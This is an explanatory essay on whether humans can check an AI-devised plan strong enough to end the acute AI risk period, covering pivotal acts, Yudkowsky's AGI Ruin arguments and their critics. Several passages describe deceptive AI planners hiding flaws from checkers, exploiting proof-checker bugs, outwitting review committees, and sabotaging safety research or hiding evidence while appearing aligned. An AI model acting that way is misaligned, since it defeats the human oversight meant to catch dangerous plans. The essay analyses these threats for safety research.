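# Whether a plan strong enough to end the acute AI risk period can still be checked by humans

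## The acute risk period, pivotal acts and what it means to check a plan

People who fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity disagree about how that danger might end and how much AI could help end it. Some hope that a capable AI could propose a plan, which people would read carefully and carry out only if they found it sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks this would not work. The disputed claim is that the danger will end only if someone carries out a plan so powerful that people would need an AI to devise it, and that no human could check such a plan well enough beforehand to know it was safe.

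Either sentence could be false while the other is true. People may be able to write a sufficient plan themselves, or they may be able to check a plan they could never have written, much as a person can confirm the answer to a crossword clue they couldn't solve.

### The acute risk period

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some developer could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The period ends when something does reliably prevent it, for example because nobody can get the necessary hardware, or because defences have become good enough that the world would survive one rogue system. People would presumably still know how to build such an AI after the period ends.

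MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning behind the term in a fundraising appeal, working backwards from the future it wanted. It argued that a good long-run future requires a stable period in which people can take their time deciding what they want and how to get it. The acute risk has to end first, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure to turn out catastrophically. Ending that risk requires some technology that can limit it. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Its operators would use the AGI for a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI called this its "mainline" route to success and acknowledged that there were others. Its emphasis has since shifted, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists cooperation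 to halt AI progress as a priority.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a metaphor to give a reason to expect such a period to end. Researchers are dealing cards from a deck. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, and dealing them leaves the aces in the deck. A black ace is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that destroys the world, and a red ace is a superintelligence that makes the future go well. There may also be a joker, which prevents anyone from ever drawing an ace. The researchers keep dealing until an ace or the joker appears.

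Extinction would also end the acute risk period. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist better known as davidad, therefore asks which strategy for building an AI system would best help people end the period ethically, without the system creating catastrophic risks of its own that would be worse than the status quo. Other researchers ask how to build an AI that shares everything humans value, or one that does exactly what its operators specified. Davidad regards those as possible subproblems that probably don't have to be solved first.

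His standard for a good strategy is a strong Pareto improvement, an economist's term for a change that leaves every party better off by its own standards. The parties are a coalition of AI decision-makers powerful enough to carry out the strategy. The standard uses their actual preferences and assumes they are as well informed as is feasible. That assumption already involves checking, since decision-makers can hardly be well informed about a plan that nobody can assess.

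How much risk a plan can acceptably carry depends on the risk of the status quo. Someone who thinks the world is almost certain to end without a plan will accept a terrifying one. Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that he would take a powerful AI that did the job with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Anyone who puts the background risk at a few percent would have to refuse that AI, and davidad's word "ethically" might rule it out in any case.

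### Pivotal acts

A *pivotal act* is a single deliberate act that ends the acute risk period, or changes humanity's prospects by a comparable amount. Arbital's wording is stricter, requiring "a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital also calls the term "guarded", which means that writers should not stretch its meaning.

When someone shows that a project matters less than its backers had thought, the backers are tempted to look for a chain of possible effects that could still make it relevant. Arbital gives the example of a researcher who wants an AI safety grant to write about driverless lorries putting truckers out of work. The researcher argues that unemployment could slow growth, that slow growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link is possible, but trucking jobs are only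 one of many small inputs to economic growth, and the paper would leave the AI problem unchanged.

By contrast, Arbital describes a pivotal case in which an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to make AI safe, and they might fail. But they would have centuries of working time where their rivals had months, and they would not exist without the AI. In the card metaphor, raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

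Arbital does not count achievements such as curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis as pivotal acts. It treats a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

One of the rejected candidates bears directly on the dispute. Arbital discusses a dialogue about an untrusted AI whose makers confine it more and more tightly, until it can only output formal proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the makers learn only that the theorem is provable. It is hard to imagine an output that is easier to check, but nobody knows a theorem whose provability would save the world. According to Arbital, MIRI would treat such a device as a high research priority if a reader thought of such a theorem.

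In older texts, a "pivotal" event could also be a disaster, such as an AI wiping out humanity. Arbital changed its definition in late 2021 because researchers kept needing a word for beneficial acts alone, and most writers now use "pivotal" only in that sense. The difference affects arguments about difficulty, because wrecking the world is probably much easier than securing it.

The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that people use the term too loosely, for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replies that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for using the time, which seems right. For example, if somebody had a method that was sure to work provided humanity survived another six years, a six-year delay would be enough. Another commenter would rather drop the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous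 range of actions and sends people looking for heroic deeds. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for aiming instead at a *pivotal process*, in which many acts by many people and institutions add up to the same effect.

An AI system is *passively safe* if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its goals or design. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, and Arbital gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A nuclear reactor core, by contrast, stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the design features that keep it from melting down. Yudkowsky argues that any AI able to perform a pivotal act resembles the reactor core.

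### Tracing, guarantees and compliance

In this debate, "verification" refers to at least three different tasks, and people often misunderstand one another because they confuse them.

A town councillor with some training could go through the bridge design with the engineer. The engineer would show the load from a full lorry at mid-span, the girder that carries it, how far the girder bends, and the joint that takes up the expansion in summer. By the end, the councillor would know what each part does and what will happen when traffic crosses. This is a *tracing check*, in which the checker works out what each step of a plan will cause.

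The councillor could instead ask for a certificate that no combination of vehicles under 40 tonnes will strain any part of the bridge beyond its limit. If the certificate comes with calculations that anyone can redo by following fixed rules, the councillor or a computer can check them for errors without knowing why the engineer chose an arch. This is a *guarantee check*, which means checking a proof or certificate that a plan stays within stated limits, without following every step of the plan. It covers only the stated limits, so a certificate about vehicle weights doesn't show that the bridge is safe in high wind.

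*Compliance verification* means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised, as when an inspector checks that a bridge contractor has used the grade of steel in the contract and tightened the bolts. This is separate from checking whether the plan was safe, because a contractor can follow a bad design faithfully or cheat on a good one. In AI policy, the party being checked would typically be a state or a company that has agreed to limits on what it builds.

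A very large guarantee check took place in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof took the form of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had answered four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

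- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- Does the code prove that statement, and not some lookalike? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

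None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument. They established the result without explaining it, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A tracing check, in which people do follow the argument, is proving much slower. The original proof would fill some 60,000 pages if written out, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has drafted a guide for human readers and links to it from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 22 November version of the guide ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

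People can therefore be fully confident in something that none of them yet understands. It is less clear how far this applies to plans. The Riemann hypothesis is an exact statement, and mathematicians agree on what it means even though no one has proved it. A plan for the world would need a *specification*, an exact written statement of what it must and must not do, and "causes no catastrophe" is far too vague for a machine to check.

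### Honest and dishonest planners

The value of a check also depends on who wrote the plan. Suppose a bridge has 1,000 welds and an inspector tests 100 of them at random. If a careless welder has left 30 bad welds scattered about, the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If a saboteur has spoiled a single critical weld, the inspector has only a 10% chance of finding it, and no chance if the saboteur saw in advance which welds would be tested.

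An honest planner's mistakes don't depend on where the checker is looking, and the checker can ask it where the plan is most likely to fail and get a useful answer. A deceptive planner will put the flaw where the checker will miss it, and will answer the same question with a decoy. Deception is a particular problem for tracing checks, because the person tracing the plan's consequences sees only the ones they think of. Yudkowsky argues that, even among people, understanding a plan is no guarantee if its author is as clever as the reader and is trying to fool them. In his question, Davidad makes a similarly suspicious assumption that when several possible systems would score equally well in training, training produces the most dangerous one.

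Guarantee checks hold up better against dishonesty, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. A dishonest planner would have to target the checking program instead. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this worry reached Lean during 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner calls the concern theoretical, and had not seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked to. He still wrote a checker that is formally proved never to accept a false proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it on Alpöge's code. They also ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. The one way left for a planner to cheat would be to persuade people to accept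 a valid certificate for the wrong statement.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For years the dispute concerned a hypothetical AI that could work out things people could not. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude has now helped to solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. It quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that, a week earlier, forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, systems able to cause a catastrophe may be close, and so may systems able to propose ways of preventing one. But a plan for ending the acute risk period cannot be definitely tested beforehand, because a full trial would mean carrying it out. People who receive such a plan from an AI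 will have to judge it before they act on it, or decide not to use it.

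## The argument that no checkable plan is strong enough

Yudkowsky thinks that people who receive such a plan will be unable to judge it. He gives his reasons in items 5 to 7 and 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list. He posted it on a forum in June 2022, and MIRI has an edited version on its website, last updated in May 2025. The edited version has "pivotal use" instead of "pivotal act" in items 6 and 7, but items 28 to 30 are worded the same in both. The quotations below are from the forum post, except where the two versions are compared.

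### What the six items claim

In item 5 Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't build a very weak AI and declare victory, because somebody else will later build a stronger one. People often ask him why nobody uses AI only for some task that seems safe. He almost always answers either that the task takes a kind of thinking that is already dangerous, or that doing it would leave a careless rival free to destroy the world six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

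In item 6, he argues that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to do "some single very large thing" that stops everyone else. His usual example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train AI), which he doesn't advocate but offers as a rough measure of the power required.

In item 7, Yudkowsky rejects the obvious way out, a "pivotal weak act", which others call a *weak pivotal act*. This would be a use of AI that is strong enough to end the acute risk period but needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. It must also be something people can't already do without AI, since otherwise they would have no reason to wait for one. He writes that "nothing like that exists".

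Items 28 to 30 are about the AI's output. An AI that is smarter than people in some domain will consider options they would never think of, so they can't go through all the possibilities it examined. Its plan also has to work in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell from reading it whether the consequences will be good. Item 30 combines these points. If people can't already perform a pivotal act, the AI must have worked out something they don't know, at least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't work out everything the plan will do from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

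He calls such an output "another form of pivotal weak act", even though the AI that produced it might be extremely powerful. The two are similar because a reliable check, like weakness, would let people use the AI without having to trust it.

Item 30 covers only acts that people can't "go do right now", so it wouldn't apply to a sufficient plan that people already had. Yudkowsky had discussed that possibility in September 2021, in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. According to Ngo and Yudkowsky's record, he said of the necessary act that "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". He added that, as far as he could tell, no such act was within human reach.

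### Five premises

Yudkowsky didn't set the argument out as numbered premises and a conclusion, so the version below is a reconstruction, and the wording isn't his.

1. *Strength.* A plan is strong enough only if it stops every other developer from building an AI that causes a global catastrophe.
2. *Complexity.* A plan with so large an effect is either too complicated for people to follow or rests on facts they don't know.
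3. *Dilemma.* If people can check a plan, they could have devised it and carried it out without the AI.
4. *Standard.* People can safely approve a plan only after a tracing check, in which they work out what each step will cause.
5. *Present means.* Nothing that people can do unaided is strong enough.

The conclusion is that no plan is both strong enough and checkable.

Reconstructing an argument this way can make it look more rigid than it is. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for the premises and conclusion of the wider argument that AGI will ruin the world. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) gave five premises in reply, but cautioned that people's real reason for expecting ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". Yudkowsky's items should be read the same way. He states them flatly, but an odd counterexample to one premise wouldn't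 show that he is wrong about the plans people are likely to see.

### Two routes to the conclusion

Premises 3 and 5 together imply that a plan people can check is too weak. Suppose an AI drafts a campaign to persuade the public and the heads of AI companies that the race to build AGI should stop, and the organisers read every message before it goes out. Yudkowsky's example is GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. By premise 3, a large team of good writers could have written and posted the same messages. By premise 5, nothing such a team could do would be enough, and at least one developer will read the messages and carry on.

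Premises 2 and 4 start from a plan that is strong enough. Suppose the AI instead supplies a list of DNA sequences to order from a commercial laboratory, with instructions for mixing the proteins that come back. The proteins are meant to assemble themselves into a microscopic factory that builds machines to disable AI chips all over the world. This plan is strong enough because, if it works, no other developer can build AI. By premise 2, the plan depends on facts about those proteins that no biologist knows. By premise 4, the operators can't safely approve it until they have worked out what each step will cause, and they can't do that without those facts, so the plan is uncheckable.

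Ngo asked whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends DNA sequences to the laboratory itself or people read them and retype them into an email. The people add safety only if they understand what they are typing. Later in the conversation, he allowed that a planner built to solve purely hypothetical problems might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous.

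The claim that any checkable plan is too weak is logically the same as the claim that any strong enough plan is uncheckable, because each rules out a plan that is both checkable and strong enough. Yudkowsky therefore has two arguments for one conclusion, and a critic has to defeat both. Showing that people can check plans they couldn't have invented would refute premise 3, but it wouldn't show that the operators could tell what a list of DNA sequences would do.

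Suppose someone thinks each of premises 2 to 5 has an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent. Each argument's pair of premises then has a 64% chance of holding, and having the second argument raises the chance that at least one pair holds to 87%. But the premises aren't independent, because premise 1 determines what a plan must achieve in both arguments. If stopping most developers for ten years would be enough, a simpler plan might do it, contrary to premise 2, and people might manage it by themselves, contrary to premise 5.

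Premise 4 also matters more than the pairing suggests. Premise 3 is fairly plausible if "check" means a tracing check, since someone who can work out what every step of a plan will cause can probably come close to writing it. It is much less plausible for a guarantee check. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. A defender could limit premise 3 to tracing checks, but then premises 3 and 5 show only that no *traceable* plan is strong enough, and the defender needs premise 4 to rule out approving a plan based on a guarantee.

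### "None exists" and "nobody knows of one"

Yudkowsky makes claims of different strengths about weak pivotal acts. In item 7 he writes that none exists and that there is no reason why one should. In item 11 he writes that such acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". In his preamble he says that nothing on the list is about what is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. People could read and use that textbook, and it would be strong enough, but if it came from an AI they didn't trust, they would still have to tell it from a clever forgery.

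Yudkowsky gave Ngo an even clearer case. Suppose aliens promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He said this would make it plausible to save the world, because a fairly shallow AI might find the proof. A computer could check it, even though people couldn't have produced it themselves. So Yudkowsky accepts that an output could be both checkable and strong enough, but he objects that no such bargain exists in the real world. That remains true now that an AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

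A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find, but the strength of that evidence depends on the search. The forum post says that nobody "in this community", meaning the fairly small group who discuss AI risk there, has named a weak pivotal act. The edited text drops those words, so the claim now covers everybody, though the text describes no wider search. Yudkowsky also says that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics will entertain, and that he has a better one in mind than burning GPUs but won't name it. If other people are also withholding ideas, the lack of public proposals is weaker evidence than it seems.

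If no weak pivotal act exists, looking for one is a waste of time. If people have only failed to find one so far, the search may still be worth some effort, but it would be foolish to rely on its success.

### "All the effects" and "enough of the effects"

The task in item 29 is to determine whether a plan's consequences will be good. Item 30 sets a far harder task, understanding "all the effects" of a sequence of actions, which nobody can do for any plan. The organisers who read every message in the persuasion campaign still don't know how those messages will affect the next election. If safe approval required knowing all the effects, people could never safely approve anything, including a decision to do nothing.

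A more reasonable standard is to know enough about the effects to rule out a catastrophe. The councillor inspecting a bridge can be sure it will carry the traffic without knowing how it will affect house prices. But under this standard, premise 4 needs an argument, because it is no longer obvious that people must trace every step.

Yudkowsky asks only for "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI won't kill literally everyone, so premise 4 can't rest on a demand for certainty. The better argument for it is that the checkers may have no reason to trust the planner. A deceptive planner would hide the flaw among the effects that look minor, so a checker would have to look at nearly everything to know enough. On this reading, premise 4 applies to planners that people have no other reason to trust. If they had good reason to trust the AI, they could approve its plan after a looser check, but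 their confidence would then come mostly from what they knew about the AI rather than from reading the plan.

A similar problem affects the word "unaided" in premises 3 and 5. Yudkowsky says that human scientists and engineers could overcome every difficulty on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. So perhaps people could *eventually* devise any plan they can check. But premise 5 is about what they can do *now*, and the two premises can be combined only if they refer to the same period. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few developers would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. Premise 3 is much harder to believe if it means that people could devise and carry out any plan they can check within that time.

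The phrase "facts they don't know" in premise 2 also leaves a gap. People may be able to confirm a fact that they didn't know before the AI told them. If a week in a laboratory would settle how one of the proteins folds, the operators could check the AI's claim about it. Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century suggests that he means a deeper ignorance, which even a correct design wouldn't remove.

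### A laboratory like one's own

Yudkowsky asserts in item 7 that nothing strong enough to stop all other developers is weak enough to be safe, but he argues for this only briefly. One reader of the post agreed that it is hard to prove a negative and offered a supporting argument.

Suppose a careful laboratory wants to use its AI to stop careless laboratories. Those laboratories have their own plans, security staff and guarded data centres, so the AI has to be able to get past all of these. The careful laboratory has the same things, so an AI that can disrupt the others can presumably disrupt its makers too, and could take full control of the computers it runs on. Its makers' safety then depends on its goals, because they can't rely on it being unable to harm them.

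This argument is persuasive for any plan that works by force or stealth, but weaker for plans in which the AI does only part of the work. If an AI helped officials draft a licensing law, and the police closed the laboratories that broke it, the AI would have helped stop them without being able to break into anything. Another reader raised a similar objection, asking whether people had really exhausted the possibilities of talking to the leaders of the main laboratories. Someone answered that too many competitors would have to agree, in China as well as the United States, and that cheating would be tempting and hard to detect. That answer relies on premise 5 instead of the argument about laboratories.

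The argument also concerns how dangerous the AI is, and a dangerous AI could in principle write a short, clear plan. The argument supports item 30 only if the human reviewers are also counted as part of the laboratory's defences. That seems fair, at least for an AI that wants to deceive, because an AI that can outwit the security staff of several rival companies can probably outwit a review committee too.

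Someone can accept that a powerful AI is dangerous without concluding that it should be used for a pivotal act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes item 7 with approval and takes it as a reason why no actor should try to bring about a pivotal outcome alone.

### Definition, fact and knowledge

Premise 1 defines "strong enough", which is clearer in the edited text of item 6 than in the post. The post begins "We need to align the performance of some large task", while the edited text has "Success in AI alignment means aligning the performance of some large task". Although a definition can't be false, it can prejudge a dispute. Ngo complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", though he was willing to work within it for the rest of the conversation.

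Premises 2 and 5 are empirical. Premise 2 is about what it takes to produce very large effects, so evidence from history and engineering bears on it. Premise 5 describes the present, so it could stop being true within a few years. MIRI now works for an international halt to AI progress, which would be pointless if it were certain that people could not do enough by themselves.

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about knowledge. Premise 3 links the ability to recognise a good plan with the ability to produce one. Its second half, about carrying the plan out, is also partly an empirical question about money, skill and political power. Premise 4 is about how much people must know before they are justified in acting, which depends on how much risk they are willing to accept.

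Eight members of the alignment team at Google DeepMind rated Yudkowsky's items in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The sample is small, and some of them worked from one-line summaries. Item 28, that people can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options, was among the items they agreed with most. They disagreed about item 30. One person rejected it on the grounds that verifying is easier than generating, and another because of the pivotal act framing.

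Item 7 divided them too, and those who agreed with it attached conditions. One agreed "if the bar is 'prevent any other AGI from coming into existence'", and another agreed if a pivotal act has to be a discrete, powerful action that changes the whole situation. Item 6 drew some of the strongest disagreement on the list. The team accepted that the acute risk period has to end, but not that a few people must end it with one unilateral act. They listed the questions behind their most divided answers, starting with how powerful a plan needs to be to save the world.

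## How much a plan must achieve, and whether one act must achieve it

According to Premise 1, a plan is strong enough only if it stops every other developer from building an AI that causes a global catastrophe. If a plan could be strong enough without stopping all of them, a simpler plan might be enough, and people would have a better chance of checking it.

### What "burn all GPUs" measures

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", which he imagines being done by tiny machines that hunt down AI chips all over the world. He wouldn't want to use a powerful AI this way, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment and making them safe would be needlessly hard. He chose the example partly because naming an act he seriously favoured would start an argument about how he dared to suggest it. If someone objects to burning GPUs, he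 can reply that the example is only "a mild overestimate" of the power someone would need. He adds that if it weren't an overestimate, it would be the smallest act that works, and he would have to recommend it.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks whether each proposal would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He finds that many fail, either because the system would be too weak to do that or because the method wouldn't make such a strong system safe.

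The example roughly shows how large an act must be, but not how long its effect must last. In different items Yudkowsky describes stopping a rival who would otherwise destroy the world in six months, a year, two years or three years. Arbital's definition uses a timescale of a billion years. Burning every chip once would leave the chip factories standing, so the effect would wear off unless the machines stayed to burn new chips too. Yudkowsky probably has a lasting effect in mind. He writes in item 4 that having all the powerful developers hold back together "just delays this time limit", unless hardware and software progress stopped completely across the whole Earth. He expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and weaker and weaker ones after that. A plan that stopped only today's leaders would therefore become less adequate every year.

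Item 7 requires something that "prevents any other AGI from coming into existence", which is more than premise 1 does. The world would survive a careless company building a hostile AGI if defences were good enough. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, prefers the term "AI defence system" to "pivotal act", partly because it leaves open what form the protection takes. She doesn't think this makes the job easy, since somebody would still have to build an AI both safe and capable enough to run the defence.

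### Ending, shortening, delaying and lowering

A plan can end the acute risk period, shorten it, delay it, or lower the risk in each year it lasts. Only the first meets premise 1, but the others could still save the world.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year and the acute risk period lasts ten years. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%.

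If researchers perfect the necessary defences in five years instead of ten, they shorten the period and the total risk falls to about 23%. If governments instead agree to freeze AI development for five years, and developers then carry on as before, the risk over the next ten years is also about 23%, because only five of those years are dangerous. But the other five dangerous years are still to come, so the total risk is still 40%.

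A freeze does more good if people use the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates roughly how much good a freeze must do to be worthwhile. (Carlsmith is employed by Anthropic but writes for himself.) While the world waits for safe superintelligence, about 0.75% of people die each year from other causes. He puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades. Whether a delay meets this test depends on how fast the risk is falling, and very little on how high it was at the start.

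By this standard, a plan can be well worth carrying out even if it doesn't end the acute risk period. Carlsmith also warns against imagining one big pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes unchanged. He prefers restraints that apply again at each new level of AI ability, with clear conditions for moving to the next.

MIRI's leaders have also come to rely on delay. According to Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025), they thought in early 2024 that humanity shouldn't try to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. Instead, it should find ways to create smarter humans, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to them. That would take a long time, so it would probably require a long global halt first. The halt could count as part of a pivotal act because it comes with a plan for using the time.

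### Ten years of risk, worked through

Lowering the yearly risk can greatly reduce the total risk without any dramatic act. If the risk is the same 5% a year for ten years, a single measure that removes nine tenths of it leaves 0.5% a year, or about 5% over the decade. Three smaller measures that each halve the remaining risk lower it to 2.5%, then 1.25%, then 0.625% a year, or about 6% over the decade. A fourth would lower the total to about 3%, which is less than the single large measure leaves.

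This result depends on the measures being independent and on the yearly risk staying the same. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe over ten years under other assumptions, all invented for illustration.

| Assumption | No measures | One measure that removes nine tenths | Three measures that each halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year, independent measures | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| 5% every year, but the three measures fail together | 40% | 5% | 22% |
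| Yearly risk rises steadily from 5% to 23% | 78% | 13% | 16% |
| 5% every year, but every measure stops working after year five | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% every year, independent measures | 99.9% | 40% | 48% |

The three measures fail together if they all miss the same half of the dangers. For example, three companies might each run a program that watches for misbehaving AI, and all three programs might miss the same kinds of misbehavior. The second and third programs then add nothing, and the total risk is more than three times as high as it would be with independent measures. The figure for the single large measure doesn't change, because there are no other measures for it to overlap with.

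There are good reasons to expect the yearly risk to rise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a 2026 statement in which senior people from the main Western AI companies ask for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. But a rising risk does little to favour one large measure over three small ones, since in the table it roughly triples the total in both cases. It does favour finishing sooner, because the later years carry the most risk.

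The fourth row is more worrying, because better AI might defeat the measures themselves. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026), Irving, the chief scientist of a new research nonprofit called Resolution, predicts a "phase shift" as models become more intelligent than people. Until then, people can mostly judge what a model produces and correct its errors. After that, he expects developers to train each new generation more and more on feedback that depends on earlier models. Any measure that relies on people judging an AI's work could then fail, and several could fail at once, but a single large measure that relied on human judgement would do no better.

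Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts may come from the size of the starting risk. If the risk is 50% a year, halving it three times cuts the total over a decade from near certainty to about 48%, which is much better but still a terrible gamble. Someone who believes the risk is that high will want to end the period as fast as possible. Even an optimist needs it to end eventually, because a risk of 0.625% a year adds up to about 47% over a century.

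Under Premise 1, a plan must also stop *every* other developer. How much risk each extra developer adds also depends on how correlated their failures are. Correlation weakens a set of defences, but it reduces the risk that each extra developer adds. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of building an AI that kills everyone. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 75%. If they use the same methods and would fail in the same circumstances, the chance stays at 50%, and stopping only one of them doesn't reduce it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about rival countries, where a second country that rushes ahead adds to the danger if its failures aren't fully correlated with those of the first.

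### Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, accepts much of Yudkowsky's case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that getting everyone not to build it would be a difficult policy problem. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall substantially. He lists three ways aligned AI systems could reduce the risk.

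- They could advance alignment research. Christiano expects AI to become useful for generating ideas, spotting problems in them and suggesting changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. Better methods would make the next systems safer to build and might shorten the risk period.
- They could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, which would give developers and governments a reason to hold back.
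- They could use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If well-behaved AI systems are already competing for the easy profits, for example, a newcomer will find it harder to get rich quickly.

Carlsmith cites Christiano and suggests that the result might be a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". His own list is longer and includes finding and fixing weak computer security, watching for rogue AI, blocking AI manipulation and preparing for engineered diseases. It also includes free energy, though he doubts that this is the best focus for people worried about safety.

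If this is right, the claim that no weak pivotal act exists matters much less. Several safe acts might together be sufficient even if no single safe act is. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He isn't sure that it exists, or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit.

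However, Christiano's three mechanisms aren't independent, because they all assume the AI systems are already aligned. If the systems only appear to be aligned, they could sabotage the research, hide the evidence that would have alarmed people, and use the free energy themselves. Carlsmith names three basic objections to using AI for safety: people might be unable to judge its work, it might do safety work badly on purpose, and an AI able to help might also be able to take over. Any of these problems could defeat several measures at once, as in the second row of the table.

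Christiano also objects to how much power an AI company would hold in many of Yudkowsky's examples. The company gains overwhelming force and uses it only for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano argues that the same force would let the company dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. He agrees that restricting powerful computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

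This seems a strong argument against relying on a company that acts alone. It undermines the idea that a forcible act is more realistic than politics. It doesn't prove that the political route will work, since both routes may be unlikely to succeed.

### A process made of many acts

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course but objects to a single person, institution or AI system trying to bring about the whole change. He had argued in an earlier post that merely intending to do so has bad side effects.

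Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a worldwide network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it causes less alarm and doesn't require an AI laboratory staffed by people willing to attack other companies. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that it will succeed.

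Yudkowsky replied with hostile questions about who would run the world dictatorship that controlled the pulse devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. A proposal can easily sound less frightening if its author leaves the details vague, and nobody can tell whether Critch has a gentler plan until he describes it more exactly.

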